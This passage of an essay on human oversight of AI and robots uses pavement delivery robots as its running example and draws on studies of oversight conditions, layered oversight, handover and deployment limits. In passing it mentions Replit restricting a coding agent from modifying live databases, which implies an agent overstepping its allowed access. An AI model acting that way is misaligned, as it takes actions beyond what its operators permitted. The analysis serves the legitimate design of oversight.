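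Vaccaro and colleagues could compare teams with AI alone in only 171 of their 1,955 results, and those experiments may be unusual. Average scores are also a poor measure of how useful a human backup is. Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases and makes one fatal mistake. If a supervisor prevents the death but spoils 20 routine answers, the team is less accurate than the machine alone, yet most of us would still want the supervisor.

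People are sometimes the right ones to cover a machine's limits, but not always. A second machine may be better at catching errors, or the first may be able to stop safely. Wood and Rebera give a stronger reason for keeping people involved, which is that a machine cannot take responsibility. It has no money to compensate a victim and no career to lose, so a person or an organisation must answer for what it does, however capable it becomes. But this does not settle who should watch the machine, or whether anyone should. The owner of a building, for example, can answer for its lifts without putting an attendant in each one.

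### When machines make up for people

Machines also make up for human limits. The Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg came with automatic emergency braking, which could have made up for an inattentive driver if Uber had not turned it off.

Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that people can exhaust. They imagine a military commander who can manage the threats she faces now but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She might let an automatic system intercept incoming missiles so she can concentrate on decisions that need her. If she cannot inspect the system, they advise her to use it only if the alternatives are worse, and to limit what it may do. She has to decide this before she is too tired to judge her own condition.

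Researchers rarely update large reviews because reading new studies takes so much work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues gave the job to AI agents, which screened 15,495 records and extracted the results from relevant papers. Another agent, built on a different company's model, then checked random samples of 30 papers at each stage and agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions about full papers. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and took full responsibility for the conclusions.

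In this arrangement, one machine does work the researchers don't have time for and another checks it, while people check a sample and take responsibility for the results. Errors may still get through, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes and the human checks were small. But no team could realistically repeat the whole review by hand every few weeks, so the researchers would have to choose between automated checking and an out-of-date review.

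### Why a better machine can be harder to help

A better machine usually needs less help, but its remaining failures can be harder for people to deal with. These failures are likely to be unusual, since developers tend to fix the common ones first. People can also lose vigilance and skill, as Bainbridge described. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people working with capable AI may intervene when it is already doing better than they would, and fail to intervene when it meets an unfamiliar case.

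Suppose a machine handles 10,000 cases a year and gets 100 wrong. Its supervisor encounters about two failures a week and catches 90 percent of them, so ten a year get through. An improved version gets one case wrong each year. The supervisor, now out of practice, has a 30 percent chance of catching it, so on average 0.7 failures a year get through.

The public is much safer with the improved machine, even though its supervisor now catches a smaller share of failures. But a company that still assumes the supervisor catches 90 percent will expect only 0.1 failures a year to get through, a seventh of the true figure. If it uses the machine for more dangerous work because of that estimate, it may lose much of the safety it gained.

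Updates cause a different problem, because people may have learned the limits of a version that no longer exists. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator of an AI system to an animal handler who can read subtle signs of what the animal is about to do. This familiarity takes time to develop, and a dog's temperament changes slowly. But Wood and Rebera observe that developers may replace a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed it. Nine of the ten highest-ranked robot control systems in Playground's November 2026 list had come out in the previous three months. A worker who knew August's best system well would have had little experience with its successors.

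An update can also make a system better on average but worse at something it used to do well. Its users then have no reason to be careful with that task until the system fails at it. The same can happen when a company puts a familiar model to a new use. Someone who had found a Claude model careful in conversation for months would have had little warning that it might hand a toddler a knife when controlling a robot.

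## How designers can reduce the work and share it fairly

Machines will keep needing help for some time, but designers and managers largely determine in advance how much help they need and who provides it. They can improve the machine, give it a narrower task, change its surroundings, support the people who deal with its failures, or decide not to use it. It usually makes sense to consider these options in that order, because if a failure is prevented, nobody has to be alert, trained or paid to deal with it. Safety engineers reason similarly. Kroll and colleagues prefer redesigning a system to eliminate a hazard over adding controls to contain it, because controls can make the system more complicated.

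A pavement delivery robot is a useful example because it fails in such an ordinary way. When something blocks its path, it stops.

### Who rescues a delivery robot

In *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) describe more than 120 hours of fieldwork with delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. A shopkeeper told them that when a parked bike blocks a robot, "it just waits until someone moves it". Company workers in casual clothes followed the robots, which appeared to travel alone, and hid in nearby buildings when customers came to collect their orders. Shop staff had to carry the food outside and load it. One cargo driver had learned to move a cart aside at lunchtime, when two robots came past together.

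In Tallinn, passers-by freed robots stuck in snow, which *Walking with Robots* (2026) calls an extreme form of "accommodation work". The researchers who observed this thought the robots' cuteness encouraged people to help, and worried that people were giving a delivery company free labour, according to *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024). In an American city, some people helped stuck robots and others ignored them.

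A designer also needs to know how often this happens. Suppose a company runs 50 robots in a town and each makes ten trips a day. An obstacle stops one trip in 20, or 25 a day. The company sends observers to walk with the robots and record who frees them.

| Who frees the robot | Rescues per day | Time for each | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passers-by | 12 | 1 minute | Themselves |
| Shop and café staff | 5 | 3 minutes | Their employers |
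| The company's field workers | 8 | 20 minutes, with travel | The company |

The company's own records might show only eight rescues, because a robot drives on after a passer-by has moved a bike. A manager who relies on these records will think the robots much more independent than they are. Passers-by spend 27 minutes a day in total on free help, which hardly sounds like exploitation, but they save the company far more time than they spend. Field workers would need another five hours and 40 minutes a day for the same 17 rescues, because they have to travel to each one.

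Counting minutes also fails to measure the most serious harm. A robot that stops on a narrow pavement can block a wheelchair user, who may then have to turn back or use the road.

### Improving the robot and narrowing its task

The robots in Seoul could have spared people some trouble by driving around them. Their software could already plan a detour, and they usually drove around dogs, signs and boxes without a sound. But their designers had left it to people to move, so when a person was in the way, a robot honked or played a recorded request to pass. One honked repeatedly at a leaflet distributor who was absorbed in a phone. Suppose our company programs its robots to go around both people and objects wherever there is room, and this cuts the number of stops from 25 to 15 a day.

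Designers can find other improvements by asking the people who will work with the machine. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues linked 83 percent of the workplace incidents they studied to AI that differed from what workers wanted. Most often, workers wanted something precise, insightful or personal and got something basic, simple or general. A language model judged whether each mismatch had caused the incident, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But asking takes little effort, and in Seoul it would have revealed an obvious problem with making shops check the robot's app separately from their till system. One owner said it was easy to miss something during busy hours.

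The company can also limit the robots' task by keeping them off the narrowest pavements, and off any street on the morning when residents put their bins out. Suppose this reduces the stops to nine a day but loses 40 of the 500 deliveries. Some shop owners in Seoul similarly stopped accepting robot orders at peak times. Limiting the task works immediately and requires no new technology. Companies may resist it because they have promised customers or investors a robot that can go anywhere.

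### Changing the surroundings

In industrial robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work successfully. In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, Floridi (2019) uses "enveloping" to mean shaping a machine's surroundings to fit its abilities. For example, engineers built a waterproof box in which a machine can wash dishes. This machine is much simpler than a robot that washes them at a sink as a person would. Amazon similarly designed entire warehouses around its robots.

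Floridi regards this as a trade-off, since a more capable machine needs less enveloping. He expected driverless cars to become a commodity once people had enveloped their environment, and he thought a driverless airport shuttle far more plausible than a driverless school bus in his village. Robotaxis have since driven hundreds of millions of miles on ordinary streets, so better machines have reduced the need for enveloping more than he expected. But Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes suggests that its cars would still benefit from electronic signals marking roadworks.

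The town could install cycle racks, lower some kerbs and mark places for bins so that the delivery robots stop less often. If racks at a few busy corners cut the stops from nine to six a day, the company's workers could do every rescue in two hours, without help from anyone else. That is less than the two hours and 40 minutes they spent on eight rescues at the start.

But people are part of the surroundings too. In an earlier abstract, *Enveloping the World*, Floridi (2013) asked whether our technologies would "force us to adjust to them". Pedestrians in Seoul often had to adjust. They stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction while the robot kept going, which Cheon and Shin call "robot privilege". *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) also describes people continually giving way. Giving way is a small courtesy for an office worker but a real effort for someone with a walking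 frame. Callers who suppress their accents for an automated phone line make a similar adjustment.

Lowering a kerb for robots also helps people with wheelchairs and pushchairs, so the town might want to do it anyway. Removing a café's outdoor tables would help only the robot company. Before changing a street, a town should find out who else would benefit, who would pay, and whether it could reverse the change if the company left. Enveloping, which means adapting a space to suit a machine, has long worked well in closed spaces such as dishwashers and warehouses. It is less reliable on a pavement, where anyone may leave a bike in the way.

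Another way to change the surroundings is to encourage more people to help. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) proposes robots that seek help playfully. A clear request is better than silence, because a passer-by may not know what a robot that has stopped needs. But a company that gets plenty of free help has less reason to improve the robot.

### What a supervisor needs

Suppose that a remote helper handles the six remaining stops. The helper looks through the robot's cameras and either guides it around the obstacle or sends a field worker. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that such a person must meet to be effective:

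- *Causal power*: the person can really change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work gives only the appearance of power.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
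- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting goal that outweighs it.

A designer can turn each condition into a test. The ones below are only illustrations.

| Condition | Test for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Send the stop command at 100 random moments, including where the phone signal is weakest, and measure how far the robot travels before it stops |
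| Epistemic access | Show helpers live views of staged stops and count how often they identify the obstacle and notice anyone the robot is blocking |
| Self-control | Stage the same stops in the first and last hours of a shift and compare the results |
| Fitting intentions | Compare how often helpers halt a robot when their bonus depends on deliveries and when it does not |

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for reducing the risk. The tests can therefore help to show both whether a helper can do the job and whether it would be fair to blame them. If the stop command fails in a tenth of the trials, the company should not blame a helper when the robot does not stop. The definition needs an exception, though, because a helper who arrives drunk lacks self-control, but most people would still hold that helper responsible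 for getting drunk.

The conditions come from philosophical, legal and psychological reasoning, and the evidence on how to achieve them is mixed. Training people on a machine's mistakes can help them recognise such mistakes later, but the benefit varies between studies. People who must think about a case before making a final decision are somewhat less influenced by the machine's answer, but they like the system less. Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective human oversight must be, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not settle this either.

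In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on these conditions in a framework from a multidisciplinary research seminar. They argue that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that someone has been assigned to it and trained. By this standard, a passer-by who moves a bike is not part of the robot's oversight, even if the help is useful.

The framework also divides oversight into at least three layers. At the real-time layer, a remote helper deals with one stuck robot. At the systemic layer, an engineer notices that robots stop outside the same café every lunchtime and changes the route, so that the helper doesn't have to keep freeing them. At the compliance layer, an official or a company officer checks that the robots meet the conditions of their permit.

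Gaube and colleagues add five questions that a designer could use to find out why a helper failed a test, for example by reversing a robot towards a wheelchair user.

- Did the helper have the right information? The rear camera may not have shown the wheelchair.
- Could the helper detect it? The wheelchair may have been visible only in a tiny corner of the screen.
- Did the helper interpret it correctly? The helper may have thought the wheelchair was empty.
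- Was the helper able to act? The helper may have seen the danger but lacked permission to stop the robot.
- Was the action feasible? The stop command may have taken too long to arrive.

Each answer requires a different fix, and only the third clearly points to more training. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting oversight and tried it on four examples, including hiring and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring example, the template showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests the template can expose gaps in an oversight plan, but the trials did not measure whether it prevents harm.

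### Murphy and Woods's three laws

A good remote helper does not make a robot fit for every street, so somebody has to decide whether to deploy it at all. In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, robots must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless that conflicts with the other two duties. In 2009 David Woods and the roboticist Robin Murphy objected that these laws make the robot responsible for safety. Legally a robot is a product, and its owner or maker is liable for what it does. They proposed three replacements, summarised here:

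1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people who work with it, taken together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as control can pass smoothly to others and the first two laws are respected.

Under the first law, our company would have to show that the robots, remote helpers and field workers can cope together, even when several helpers are ill. Showing that the robot has excellent brakes would not be enough. The second law would require the robot to give way to a wheelchair user, obey a firefighter and ignore a teenager who tells it to drive into a pond.

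The third law covers handover, the passing of control from a machine to a person or back. Murphy and Woods want designers to identify in advance the situations that require it. For the delivery robot, a smooth handover could work as follows. The robot stops where people can get past and sends the helper its position, its camera views and a list of what it has already tried. It stays still until the helper confirms that they have control. Once the robot is past the obstacle, the helper hands control back and the robot confirms this before moving. If the connection fails, the robot stays out of the way and a field worker gets a call. Murphy and Woods complained that many robots of their day had no plan for a lost signal, although every designer could predict that signals would be lost.

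These laws rest on argument and on earlier research into accidents, and they don't set a threshold that a robot must meet. Taken literally, "highest" would also ban an adequate robot whenever a safer one was possible. A more workable rule would require the standards that careful professionals already apply to comparable risks. The first law's main strength is that it restricts what people may do, so a company cannot pass the duty on to its product.

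### Preparing for difficult moments

The most direct way to apply the first law is to test people and the machine together. Boeing assumed how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS, and its simulations left out the alarms that real crews faced. Our company should test ordinary helpers on an ordinary shift, without telling them which stops it has staged, and should include wheelchair users and blind pedestrians on the pavement. Research on human oversight supports such testing, because people often catch far fewer errors than their employers assume. The evidence that these tests predict rare emergencies is weaker, and Gaube and colleagues warn that standard methods may not capture everything that affects oversight.

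Six stops a day are easy to staff for, but a snowy morning is harder. If all 50 robots get stuck within an hour, freeing them takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours of work. Two field workers would need more than eight hours, and the robots would be in the way until they were freed. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout arose from a similar surge. Hiring 17 people to wait for snow would make little sense, so the company should keep the robots indoors when the forecast is bad. It can then staff for the worst day on which it chooses to operate. A company can calculate how long a given backlog would take to clear, but it has to guess how large a surge might be, and it has the least data about the events that matter most.

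A machine can also warn people before it reaches its operating limits. In *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (2017), a summary of an expert panel, Smith, Miller and colleagues ask what guidance exists for designing systems that cope when the technology's limits are exceeded. For the delivery robot, part of the answer is to send a request at the corner, before it enters a street where another robot has just got stuck, while it still has room to turn around. In Tempe, Vasquez responded promptly to an earlier alert but got almost no warning before the crash. One driver's response proves little, however, and a machine can warn only of limits it can detect. Too many warnings also lead to the alarm fatigue familiar to nurses.

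Limits on a machine's powers work even when nobody is paying attention. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, recommend giving AI full autonomy for low-risk tasks, requiring human supervision for moderate-risk ones and letting it only support human decisions where the risk is high. They offer this as a principle, not a tested method. Designers should also consider how easily someone can undo an action. Our robot could choose another pavement on its own, since it can always turn back. It should need a helper's approval to cross a road at an unfamiliar place, and it should be unable to drive along the road even if the helper tells it to. Replit made a similar change when it stopped its coding agent from modifying live databases. The case for such limits is mostly logical, since a machine cannot misuse a power it lacks. But each limit will sometimes stop the machine from doing something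 useful, and people may grow tired of approval requests and grant them without looking.

### Records, pay and the authority to stop

Most of the free rescues in the example were missing from the company's records. The robot could record each time somebody lifts it, or an obstacle disappears while it waits, without storing anyone's face. Records help only if someone has to act on them, so the company might require an engineer to change the route after three stops at the same place in a week. Kroll and colleagues support keeping records that let investigators trace a failure back to the decisions behind it, like an aircraft's flight recorder. They also admit that little research has examined whether the many proposed ways of documenting AI make it safer, and they warn that a lot of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none.

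Paying for rescues is simple when an employee does them. Sending each passer-by a few pence for moving a bike would be impractical, so the company could instead pay the town a fee based on the number of unpaid rescues, which would also give it a reason to reduce them. Shops are more complicated because the owner gets the publicity while an employee has to load the robot. One salad shop owner in Seoul was happy to take part because customers noticed the shop's sticker on the robot. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* reports that restaurant workers felt more comfortable with robots than with delivery drivers, but one worker, alone at the counter while the app vibrated and flashed, told Cheon and Shin, "I can't keep up." The company and the owner should agree who does this work, and the owner should allow paid time for it. The main reason to pay is fairness. People with enough paid time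 can presumably check more carefully, but there is little direct evidence that paying them makes machines safer.

People who see a problem also need the authority to stop the machine without being penalised for it. Even extra paperwork can act as a penalty. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who must file a report after overruling a system may let a doubtful result stand. If a helper can keep a robot running with one click but must fill in a form to stop it, the company is in effect penalising caution. The company can check for this by comparing how long the two actions take.

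Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from past disasters that explain why formal permission to object may not be enough. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and push responsibility onto operators. For example, when a stress test showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt Silicon Valley Bank, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model instead of reducing the risk. It collapsed about two and a half years later. Engineers warned repeatedly before the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, but they could not stop it.

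Some companies appoint an official critic to prevent this. In experiments, people who only play devil's advocate have a limited effect, particularly when colleagues know the dissent isn't genuine. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. They find a more promising model in the teams that keep large websites running. Managers there agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds that limit, the team can delay new features. Managers can still overrule the team, but they must explain why afterwards.

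Our company could similarly agree before launch to withdraw from any street where robots block the whole pavement more than twice in a month. Field workers would then only need to report each blockage, without having to persuade the sales department. The websites' success is encouraging, but their owners lose money whenever a site fails, whereas a delivery company loses little when its robot blocks a stranger. The town may therefore have to write the rule into the permit.

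### When not to deploy, and the cost of waiting

Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when nobody can oversee a system effectively. For the delivery robot, the answer can depend on the location. A robot on a wide pavement can wait 20 minutes for a field worker with little harm, but the same wait outside a hospital entrance might trap a patient. If the company cannot get somebody to that entrance within a minute or two, it should not send robots past it, even if they seldom stop there.

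A serious objection to all these duties is that fulfilling them can delay machines that save lives. If a city had kept robotaxis off its streets until they could handle every blackout and school bus, more people would probably have died or been injured in crashes with human drivers. Those victims would never have known that the delay had harmed them, so a cautious official could easily ignore them.

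The right amount of testing depends on what it is likely to reveal. Suppose a sepsis tool would save 12 lives a year in a group of hospitals if the staff can cope with its alerts. If they cannot, ten patients will die because of it before anyone finds out why. Three months of testing would show whether the staff can cope. If there is a one-in-ten chance that they cannot, the delay loses 2.7 lives on average (0.9 × 3) and testing saves only one (0.1 × 10), so the hospitals should start at once. If the chance is one in two, the delay loses 1.5 lives and testing saves five, so they should test first. Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but the hospitals can reduce the losses from both delay and failure by starting on a few wards, where some patients benefit immediately and a mistake harms fewer people.

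Many of the measures barely delay anything. From a machine's first day of operation, a company can pay helpers, record rescues and let workers stop the machine. Describing MCAS in the pilots' manual would not have delayed the 737 MAX for long. The objection is strongest against long approval procedures for machines that have already done well in limited use. It is much weaker for a robot that delivers salads, because customers could walk to the shop during a few more weeks of testing.
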